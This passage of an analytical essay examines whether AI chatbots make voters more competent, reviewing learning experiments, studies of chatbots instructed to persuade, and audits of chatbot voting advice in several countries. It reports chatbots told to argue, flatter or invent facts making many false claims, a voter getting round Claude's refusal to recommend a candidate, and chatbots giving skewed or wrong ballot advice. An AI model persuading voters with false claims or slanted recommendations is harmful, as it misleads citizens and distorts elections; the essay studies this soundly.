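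| British study | Agreement with true statements rose 0.13 points with a chatbot and 0.08 with search, on a seven-point scale. Agreement with false ones fell 0.18 and 0.10 |
| Young unaffiliated voters | Up about 13 percentage points on issues the person cared about, and about 4 on other issues |
| California and Texas guide | The summary reports ratings of the guide and voting intentions, not knowledge |

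BallotBot cut the error rate on in-depth questions by more than half. The answers to those questions lay further into the guide, so the chatbot mainly saved people from having to find the right passage. In about a third of their messages, participants pasted in a quiz question and so borrowed the answer. But the chatbot also made people less overconfident. With the guide, they were highly certain of a wrong answer to about 25% of the in-depth questions, compared with about 11% with BallotBot. An epistocrat should welcome that, because voters who know they don't have the answer can still look it up.

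Page cites the British result in support of his hopeful scenario, but most people still know little about politics after more than 25 years of free search engines, and a chatbot that only matches a search engine gives little reason to expect that to change. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports two American experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety, in which people likewise learned more with ChatGPT than with no help, but about as much as with Google. The hopeful scenario must therefore depend on people asking chatbots things they would never have bothered to search for. Luettgau and colleagues do find a small saving in effort, as chatbot users finished their research in about 18 minutes and search users in about 20.

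Their title also claims slightly more than their data can support. Research improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones by 0.26 on the scale of their statistical model. They estimate chatbots' advantage over search at 0.02, but it could plausibly be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.13. So chatbots might have been a third less effective than search or 50% more effective. The chatbots were also 2024 models, and current ones are much more capable and can search the web themselves.

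### Who gained

None of the four experiments has shown that less-informed people learned more than others, though the BallotBot experiment comes closest. After the quiz, Ash and colleagues asked participants how much they would need to be paid to answer one more question, using a bidding method that rewards honesty. Participants who had known little about their measure asked for 47 cents with the guide and about 41 cents with the chatbot. Those without a college education asked for 45 cents with the guide and 33 with the chatbot. Both differences appeared only when participants had seen their quiz scores, perhaps because the others did not realise how much the chatbot had helped them.

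This shows that the chatbot made learning feel easier for some of the people an exam would be most likely to exclude. It doesn't show that they learned more, because the main results don't break down the accuracy gain by prior knowledge. About 80% of the participants had been to college, so the experiment provides little evidence about voters with the least education.

Sevi's participants were all young and unaffiliated, so her study can't compare them with well-informed partisans. It does show that people whom ordinary voting advice applications tend not to reach can learn from one if somebody gives it to them. The 13 points would be more impressive if the comparison group used an official guide than if it had no information, but Macdonald doesn't say what that group did.

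Some weaker evidence supports the case for epistocracy. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people who used chatbots every day had 2.4 times the odds of reporting a larger gain in political knowledge from a voting advice chatbot, compared with people who rarely or never used chatbots. These gains are self-reported, and daily users may have reported larger ones because they like chatbots more. Jaidka and Furniturewala conclude in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News* that searching through a chatbot can widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women.

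A bigger problem is that experimenters give people the adviser, whereas in real life people have to choose to use it. In a survey just after the British general election of 2024, about 13% of eligible voters had recently asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs. Stanford puts the share of Americans who use chatbots to learn about elections at 10 to 15%. Suppose an adviser adds 14 points to every user's score, but 60% of well-informed voters use it and only 20% of the others do. The average gain is then 8.4 points among the well informed and 2.8 among the rest, so the gap between them grows by 5.6 points.

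### How long the gains lasted

About a week after the first quiz, 1,169 of the BallotBot participants took a shorter quiz without the chatbot or the guide. Both groups answered about 66% of the questions correctly. Participants also explained in writing how they intended to vote. A language model scored the quality of their reasoning, and the scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

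The chatbot's advantage had disappeared, though both groups might have learned the same amount. The experiment had no group without a source, so it couldn't show whether either group had learned anything.

About one person in seven reopened their source during the week. Those who reopened BallotBot scored 9 points higher on the second quiz than chatbot users who hadn't. Those who reopened the guide did no better on the quiz than other guide users, but their explanations scored 0.8 points higher on a ten-point scale. Because these people chose to go back, the differences may reflect who they were. Still, it's plausible that a chatbot is good for learning facts, while a document that sets out both sides' arguments is better for learning to make those arguments.

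Luettgau and colleagues measured beliefs only within a single session, and the accounts of the other two experiments mention no later test. Of the four experiments, then, only BallotBot provides evidence on whether an adviser's benefits last, and that evidence is discouraging.

Forgetting matters less for voting than for passing an exam. California posts a ballot to every registered voter, so someone can fill it in at home with a chatbot open. But people still need to remember some politics between elections to notice when a politician breaks a promise or a persuasive stranger tells them something false.

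### Whether votes changed

After election day, 913 of the BallotBot participants said whether and how they had voted. Turnout was about the same in both groups. The chatbot group was 1, 9 and 9 percentage points more likely to have voted yes on the three measures, but none of these differences is statistically significant. Their margins of error are 11 to 13 points, because only 218 to 262 people answered about each measure.

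That margin is too wide to settle the questions epistocrats care about. Althaus expected full information to change opinion by 6.5 points on average, and this experiment would probably not have detected a shift in votes of that size from BallotBot.

Sevi's larger study still found little effect on party preference or voting intention. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), an earlier version of the article, also reports weaker effects on how people judged the parties than on what they knew. Sevi suggests that young Americans may not want to join either side when politics is so polarised. Some may also have learned that the party they already leaned towards agreed with them, in which case a competent voter would not change her mind.

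The California and Texas experiment has the most promising result. Compared with people who used their preferred source, those who used the AI guide reported a stronger intention to vote, less hostility towards the other party, and a closer match between their policy views and the candidates they chose. This match is close to a measure of competent voting, and because it is based on the voter's own aims, no examiner has to decide which candidate was better. But Stanford's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and they concern what people said they would do. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) adds that users found the guide unbiased, which suggests that at least some voters would not ignore an adviser built this way.

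In the British study, researching a topic moved people slightly towards progressive views, to the same extent whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. The study did not measure votes.

Older voting advice applications that don't use chatbots seem to have more influence on votes. In two experiments during the 2024 British election, Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues found that using such an application shifted people's party preferences towards its advice and affected how they voted. Users also gained lasting knowledge of how close they were to each party. *The “opinion matching effect” (OME)* cites a review of 22 studies with more than 70,000 users, which found significant effects on turnout and vote choice but only modest gains in knowledge.

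These tools tell a voter which party suits her, while BallotBot and Sevi's chatbot mainly explained measures and positions. If that accounts for the difference, people change their votes more readily when a tool recommends a party than when it gives them reasons. This would trouble Mill, but perhaps not Brennan if the recommendations were good.

### Chatbots told to take sides

All these advisers had instructions to inform. In December 2025, Nature and Science published experiments with chatbots whose instructions were to persuade.

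In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. The American sample had 2,306 participants, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, and Scientific American reports about 1,500 in Canada and 2,100 in Poland.

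According to a research summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, the chatbots moved Americans' preferences by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, and Canadians' and Poles' by about 10. About a third of the American effect remained after six weeks. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that 2 or 3 points was "not a huge effect" but substantially more than a campaign advertisement would achieve. Americans had probably made up their minds about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris long before the experiment. On a less familiar subject, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, a chatbot moved even strong opponents by about 15 points.

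Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments so far. They had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political positions with one of 19 language models. On average, a conversation moved people about 9 points towards the model's side on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. About 40% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained a month later.

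In these experiments, giving the model personal information about participants added less than half a point to its persuasive effect, though many people fear that AI will sway voters this way. The number of checkable claims the model made mattered more, with each additional claim associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence worked better than telling them to use stories or appeal to people's moral values. In the Nature experiments, stopping the chatbots from using facts and evidence reduced their effect by more than half in Canada and by more than three quarters in Poland.

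Many of the claims were false. Checkers rated 81% of claims across the Science study as accurate, but for the most persuasive version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to concentrate on information. The researchers also estimated what would happen if a campaign combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training.

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combination |
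|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share inaccurate | 16% | 30% |
| Accurate claims (approximate) | 5 | 16 |
| Inaccurate claims (approximate) | 1 | 7 |

Someone talking to the most persuasive chatbot would therefore hear more than three times as many true claims and more than seven times as many false ones as in an average conversation.

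The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. It is more likely that models make false claims because they run out of good evidence when pushed to keep producing it. In the Nature study, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Commercial chatbots also have errors and slants, even when nobody tells them to take sides.

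These effects may be smaller outside an experiment. Nature Asia (2025) points out that Lin and colleagues' participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that it isn't clear whether the results would hold in a real campaign. Researchers also paid people to stay and talk, whereas most voters can end the conversation whenever they want. However, the technology has improved since then, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now persuades people in writing better than experts do.

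### Why hopes and fears rest on the same ability

A good adviser is useful only if voters respond to evidence. The persuasion experiments show that they do, even on subjects where they already had opinions. This counts against the view that partisans reject whatever they don't want to hear. It is probably the most encouraging finding in this research for people who prefer informing voters to excluding them.

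Voters must usually take the adviser's evidence on trust. A voter who could pick out the 7 false claims among 23 would have little need for the adviser. An adviser and an advocate may differ only by a few lines of instructions that the voter never sees, and both will seem knowledgeable and patient.

We also can't tell from a change of preference whether someone has become more competent. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* distinguishes correcting people's ignorance of a candidate's positions from manipulating them with misinformation. A Trump supporter who warms slightly to Harris might have learned what her health policy was or believed an invented statistic about it. Either would change their rating on a 100-point scale in the same way.

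The way people use a chatbot may partly protect them from being misled. In a separate part of the British study, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for a view or to flatter its users. People who researched a topic with it ended up with factual beliefs no different from those of people who used the ordinary version. Perhaps it's harder to mislead someone who arrives with her own questions than someone who has agreed to a debate. Opinions may also be easier to shift than beliefs about specific facts.

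Warnings may help too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some participants saw a general warning before talking to a persuasive model. But a warning could also make people distrust honest advisers and so stop learning from them.

Advisers could even strengthen step 2 of the case for epistocracy, because millions of people who consult the same slanted adviser will err in the same direction. In 2024, California voters rejected a minimum wage measure by 51% to 49%. Suppose 30% of voters had used one chatbot, and it had wrongly moved one in twenty of them from no to yes. That would have changed 1.5% of all votes, enough to pass the measure. This could have happened even if the chatbot had improved every one of those voters' scores on a quiz about the measure.

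### More competent voting or more correct answers

So far, the experiments mostly show that AI advisers help people answer more questions correctly. BallotBot users did better while they had it open, but had no advantage a week later. Sevi's participants knew more about the parties, but their party preferences did not change. Only the California and Texas guide has produced evidence that people chose candidates who suited them better, and that evidence would need published effect sizes and data on actual votes to be strong.

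That is a weaker result than Hall and Page hope for, but it is still a problem for suffrage exams, which measure what people know unaided. With no source to consult, the BallotBot participants answered about two thirds of the questions correctly, whereas people using the chatbot got about nine in ten of the harder ones right. If voters can consult an adviser while filling in their ballots, an exam taken without one will underestimate how well informed they are when they vote. The state could allow advisers in the exam, but then nearly everyone who could use a chatbot would pass, and the exam would mainly exclude people who couldn't or wouldn't use one.

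An epistocrat could still argue that good voting takes judgement, which no adviser can supply. A better experiment could test this by asking several thousand voters what they want from government, giving a random half of them an adviser while they fill in their ballots, and checking how well each vote matches the voter's stated aims. Researchers would need to recruit many people who know little about politics and report that group's results separately. They should also record who opens the adviser without being paid to, because if mainly informed people use it, it would widen the gap between informed and uninformed voters that it was supposed to close.

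## Audits of chatbots that voters already consult

BallotBot and the other advisers in these experiments mostly used sources that researchers had chosen. Most voters who ask AI about an election use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which relies on its training and on what it finds on the web. Researchers, regulators and journalists have audited these chatbots by asking them questions a voter might ask and checking the answers.

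### How many voters ask

Surveys disagree about how many voters do this, largely because they ask different questions.

| Country and election | Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2026 | Have used AI to look up election information | 40% |
| United States, 2026 | Are likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
| Britain, 2026 | Are open to using a chatbot to decide how to vote | 14% |
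| Britain, 2026 | Have already done so | Nearly 5% |
| Netherlands, 2025 | Are likely to ask AI for advice on candidates, parties or issues | 10% |

*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, by the Washington Post journalists Schaul and Duncan (2026), cites the 40% figure from a National Conference on Citizenship survey. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports the 15% figure from a poll of 1,892 registered voters. The British figures are from Tech Policy Press, and the Dutch figure is from AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025).

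People who use a chatbot for election information may only ask when the polls close, not how to vote. People may also use AI without planning to. In the American poll, 62% expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, and Google often puts an AI summary above its results. Some surveys leave out chatbots. After the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, *Ervaringen van kiesgerechtigden bij de Gemeenteraadsverkiezingen 2026* (Carmiggelt and van de Koppel, 2026) found that 44% of eligible voters had seen an online voting aid such as StemWijzer, but its list of answers didn't include chatbots.

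In the Netherlands, 17% of adults under 35 said they were likely to ask AI for advice, compared with 6% of those aged 55 and over. In the United States, 21% of voters of colour planned to use a chatbot, against 12% of white voters, so chatbots may reach some of the people whom a suffrage exam would exclude. But only 9% of voters who were undecided about the congressional election planned to use one, and undecided voters were less likely than others to look for information anywhere.

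Companies train their chatbots not to take sides, but voters can often get round this. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes a Los Angeles Democrat who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined. She then asked for links to progressive groups and help with strategic voting, and it advised her to support the sitting mayor. A Baltimore voter said he had spent about 20 hours on research before the previous election and one hour this time.

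### Two Dutch parties out of fifteen

Before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with two established voting advice applications, StemWijzer and Kieskompas. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) names the chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral. In more than 56% of cases, they put either the far-right Party for Freedom or an alliance of Labour and the Greens first. For one chatbot the figure was over 80%, according to the authority's press release, *AP warns* (2025). Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) reports that fifteen parties held seats in parliament at the time.

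The 56% can't prove bias by itself, because it depends on which political views the testers entered. The Dutch text of the release on Security Management has stronger evidence that four parties, including the Christian Democrats, were disadvantaged. They almost never came first, even when the views entered exactly matched the positions of one of them. The Christian Democrats later won 18 of the 150 seats.

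The authority repeated the exercise before the municipal elections of March 2026 and added Claude. Fewer than 1% of the recommendations named a specific local party, according to *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post by the email company Beeble. Local parties usually win about a third of the vote in these elections, so the chatbots probably overlooked the best match for many voters. Models have less information about local politics, where parties get little press coverage and often publish short platforms.

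The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) similarly reports that popular chatbots tend to favour certain parties when people ask whom to vote for.

### Why Japanese left-wingers heard about the Communist Party

Sho Miyazaki and Andrew Hall ran the most informative audit in the last week before Japan's general election of 8 February 2026. They invented 36,300 voters, varying their gender, region and views on 12 issues such as nuclear power, defence spending and the consumption tax. They then asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, all of which could search the web, which party each voter should support (Stanford FSI, *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, 2026).

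Changing a voter's policy views shifted the models' party recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas changing gender or region shifted them by only 0.5 to 7 points. This is reassuring, since an adviser should respond to what voters want rather than who they are. But all five models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views, although other parties held broadly similar positions. A general left-wing bias doesn't explain this, because when the researchers gave no policy views, three of the five models often recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party, and four rarely recommended the Communists.

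Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to the sources available to the models. Japan's major news organisations block AI systems from their websites to protect their copyright, but the Communist Party's daily newspaper, *Akahata*, is free online. The party's website and newspaper were among the sources the models cited most, and the models treated *Akahata* as ordinary journalism.

This explanation is plausible, though blocking the party's pages and running the same profiles again would test it more directly. If it is right, even a neutrally trained model could give slanted advice. A more intelligent model might be better at recognising a party newspaper, but it still couldn't read the articles that newspapers withhold. Miyazaki and Hall suggest that publishers negotiate access with AI companies, and that election commissions publish every party's positions in a standard machine-readable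 format.

### Better matches and a skewed result in Germany

None of these audits measured whether voters would be better off following the advice. Atkinson and Saproza (2026) tried to find out in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, using a survey of 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election. Respondents placed themselves on 11-point scales for taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy, and rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. Atkinson and Saproza gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash these answers, without demographic details, and had it pick a party for each person.

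They scored how well a party matched a voter as

match = −(w₁|x₁ − z₁| + w₂|x₂ − z₂| + w₃|x₃ − z₃|)

where x is the voter's position on an issue, z is the party's position according to a survey of political scientists, and w is the issue's importance to the voter. A perfect match scores 0. Suppose a voter is at 9 on immigration, 6 on taxes and 5 on climate, with importance ratings of 5, 2 and 3. Party A, at 10, 3 and 9, scores −23. Party B, at 7, 5 and 6, scores −15. So B suits her better overall, even though A is closer to her on the issue she cares about most.

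In just over half of cases, Gemini chose a party that matched the person better than the one they had voted for. It chose the same party in just over a third of cases and a worse match in about 12%. The average gain was equivalent to moving about 1.5 points closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance. The gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated.

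This is the best evidence so far that an adviser would most help the voters an exam would be most likely to exclude. But the study was a simulation in which no voters saw the advice, and few people describe their politics to a chatbot as three pairs of numbers. The three scales also leave out some of voters' reasons. Someone who agrees with the far-right AfD about immigration and taxes may vote for the Christian Democrats because she thinks the AfD is a threat to democracy. If Gemini advised her to vote for the AfD, the study would count that as a gain.

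Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of the sample, compared with 19% under the matching formula and just under 15% who said they had voted for it. It recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5% under the formula. When Gemini and the formula recommended different parties, both were mostly on the same side of the left-right divide. For example, the extra AfD recommendations mostly went to people whom the formula matched with the Christian Democrats or the liberal FDP.

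Atkinson and Saproza can't say why this happened. The AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training data, or Gemini may rate the Christian Democrats as more moderate on immigration than political scientists do. Gemini may also give too much weight to a voter's most important issue, which would lead it to choose Party A in the example above. A chatbot could avoid this last problem by collecting a voter's views in conversation and then applying a published formula to them, as voting advice applications do, instead of choosing the party itself.

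Most voters in this simulation got a better match, but if everyone had taken the advice, one party would have gained about ten points more than voters' views on these issues justified. An audit that reported only the average improvement would not have shown this excess gain.

The direction of the bias also varies by country. In Japan it favoured communists, in Germany the far right, and in the Netherlands one party on each side. Someone who tested American chatbots for a liberal or conservative slant could not predict any of these results.

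### Facts about the ballot

American audits have mostly checked facts rather than recommendations. In October 2026, Schaul and Duncan reported on more than 3,000 voter guides that six chatbots had made for addresses in every county. Every voter had a House race on the ballot, but 48% of the guides didn't name the address's congressional district, and 22% of the rest named the wrong one. Only about 41% of all the guides got the district right. ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri. Claude presented Wyoming's state treasurer and a candidate for school superintendent as rivals for the US Senate.

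In *AI and Elections* (2026), the American nonprofit States United reports finding factual errors in 6.9% of Google AI's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025, but none in 402 answers in early 2026. The two rounds are hard to compare because they covered different states and questions, and many of Google's later answers were only lists of links, which made no claims that could be wrong. ChatGPT's list of candidates for governor was also incomplete 88.9% of the time, and it mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its answers.

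The two audits are compatible, because States United asked general questions, such as how to register in Michigan, while the Post's journalists asked about particular addresses. A chatbot can answer a general question correctly by finding one official page, but it has to locate an address and find every race there to answer a question about that address.

The quality of the answers also depends on the language of the question and the model used. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed* that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, audited 2,400 chatbot answers. On ordinary questions, 29% of the English answers were inaccurate, incomplete or outdated, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. Cheaper models also tended to give less complete answers. José Camacho could now ask about a New York election in Spanish, but he would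 probably get worse answers than neighbours who asked in English.

Mistakes about the ballot are serious if they make someone miss a deadline. But many are easy to discover, because a voter who has read about the wrong candidates will see different names on her ballot paper. She can't, however, discover from the ballot paper that a chatbot has matched her with the wrong party.

### Why a shared mistake is worse

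Condorcet's jury theorem shows why a bias like Gemini's matters more than the same number of scattered mistakes. The theorem holds only if voters make their mistakes independently. The mistakes then mostly cancel out, and 1,001 voters who are each right 55% of the time produce a majority that is right about 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose 300 of them follow AI advisers that are right 90% of the time, while the other 701 decide for themselves as before.

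| Voters' own accuracy | Advisers | Average voter is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | None | 55% | 99.9% |
| 55% | 300 independent ones | 65.5% | Almost 100% |
| 55% | One, with 300 followers | 65.5% | 90% |
| 45% | None | 45% | 0.1% |
| 45% | One, with 300 followers | 58.5% | 90% |

With a single adviser, the average voter becomes more accurate, but the majority goes from almost never being wrong to being wrong one time in ten. When the adviser is wrong, all 300 followers are wrong together, and too few of the others are right to form a majority. So a test of individual voters would show a clear improvement even though the electorate as a whole chose wrongly more often.

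The last two rows of the table show the epistocrat's reply. Step 2 of the argument for epistocracy is that voters already make the same mistakes. If voters are right only 45% of the time on their own, the majority is nearly always wrong without help, and a shared adviser makes it much more likely to be right. We can't tell from the table which case is more realistic, because there is no agreed record of correct votes.

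In both cases, though, the majority is right exactly as often as the adviser, because the adviser decides the result. It can do this with fewer than 300 followers. At either level of accuracy, the adviser begins to decide most results once about 9% of voters follow it. In the American poll, 15% of voters said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Most of them probably wouldn't copy its answer, and they wouldn't all use the same one, so no company is likely to have this much influence yet. But many elections are closer than 55 to 45, and a smaller share of voters would be enough to decide those.

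The audits suggest that chatbots from different companies often make the same mistakes, so competition between the companies may not solve the problem. Five models from three companies recommended the Japanese Communist Party, and the Dutch authority found that the same two parties dominated the advice of four chatbots. Chatbots also copy from the same websites. The Post's journalists traced several errors to voter guides that AI appeared to have written. ChatGPT put a county in Georgia in the wrong district because it relied on a small site run by one man.

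### Bans and audits

Brazil has gone furthest in response. In March 2026, its Superior Electoral Court banned chatbots from giving voting advice, which Tech Policy Press describes as a blanket ban. The court had good reason to worry about a few foreign companies advising a large electorate. But if the German results are right, a ban takes advice away from the people who would gain most from it. Voting advice is also hard to define. A chatbot that won't recommend a candidate can still list the three who want to cut fuel taxes, and a voter can piece together most of a recommendation from such lists.

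For now, the Dutch authority has asked companies to prevent people from using their chatbots as voting aids. It also argues that any AI system that gives voting advice should have to meet the European Union's rules for high-risk AI, which include standards for accuracy and consistency. In answers to parliament on Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publications site, a Dutch minister said the government was considering whether to help safeguard the reliability and transparency of AI voting aids. According to the copy of the answers on 1848, the authority's findings had helped prompt talks with AI companies.

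An article in Tech Policy Press argues for independent audits instead. Companies would have to write down their policies on voting advice, and outsiders would check the advice against those policies. A politically independent agency could do the checking, or universities and civil society groups could if they had money and access to data. Governments could also make companies hire their own auditors, as the European Union does under its Digital Services Act. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required independent audits of AI models, but the governor vetoed it. The article also calls for chatbots to disclose when and how someone has targeted a political advertisement at a user, because OpenAI has been testing advertisements in ChatGPT.

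Audits seem better than a ban, mainly because an auditor can find bias without deciding who deserves to win. She can enter each party's published positions and count how often the chatbot names that party. If it names the Christian Democrats 5% of the time and the Party for Freedom 95% of the time, something is wrong, whichever party would govern better. A suffrage exam has no comparable check. The auditor should also publish each party's share of the recommendations given to a realistic sample of voters, since the German study shows that most people can get a better match even when the overall result is badly skewed.

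One audit isn't enough, because companies keep changing their products. Around 2 February 2026, in the middle of States United's study, Google began to replace its written answers to election questions with lists of links, and the share of its answers that mentioned official state websites fell from 55.6% to zero. Amazon stopped Alexa from making voter guides after the Post's journalists asked about errors. That was sensible, but it shows that a company can change what a great many voters hear within days, for good or bad reasons, without telling them. Auditors would need to repeat the same questions every week or so during a campaign and keep some secret so that companies couldn't prepare for them.

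### Who holds the power

AI companies decide whether a chatbot will recommend a candidate, which sources it relies on and what counts as balance. An owner with strong political views could use these decisions to help one side. Most popular chatbots are American, so voters elsewhere also depend on companies that the US government can pressure.

Newspaper owners have long had similar power, but everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same editorial, which rival papers can quote and attack. A chatbot advises people in private and words its answers differently for each person, so nobody can see the pattern in its advice without running thousands of tests. Newspaper readers also usually know which side their paper is on, whereas many people ask a chatbot because they expect it to be neutral.

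Some of the influence on chatbots' advice comes from outside the companies that make them. In Japan, newspapers blocked AI systems to protect their copyright, and a party made its own paper free. Together, these decisions seem to have changed the advice that left-wing voters would get, probably unintentionally. Others will now do this on purpose, and CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that campaigns are already formatting their material so that AI models will pick it up when they search the web. Candidates who publish a lot may gain an advantage, whatever the quality of their ideas.

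This is not quite an unannounced epistocracy, because these companies have influence through products that are popular for other reasons, and nobody chose them for their political judgement. Every citizen still has one vote and can ignore the advice. Landa and Pevnick point out that voters with equal votes may defer to whomever they consider capable, and someone who asks a chatbot about a school board election is doing much the same as Sally, who follows her sister.

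Relying on a chatbot for voting advice does resemble epistocracy in one respect, because people follow the advice in the belief that the adviser knows more than they do. One Californian told a reporter that using Claude was like having coffee with a political expert who "knew all of the research". If enough people felt this way about the same system, it would decide elections because of its supposed knowledge, without ever having to pass a test. People who fail a suffrage exam know they have lost the vote and can campaign to get it back, whereas voters whom a chatbot has steered to the wrong party have no reason to complain because they don't know it happened.

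Regulation could bring the arrangement closer to a real epistocracy. If a government licensed only the chatbots it judged competent, it would be deciding whose political knowledge should count, and the governing party would have an interest in which chatbots were approved. Published audits avoid this problem as long as voters can still use a chatbot that did badly.
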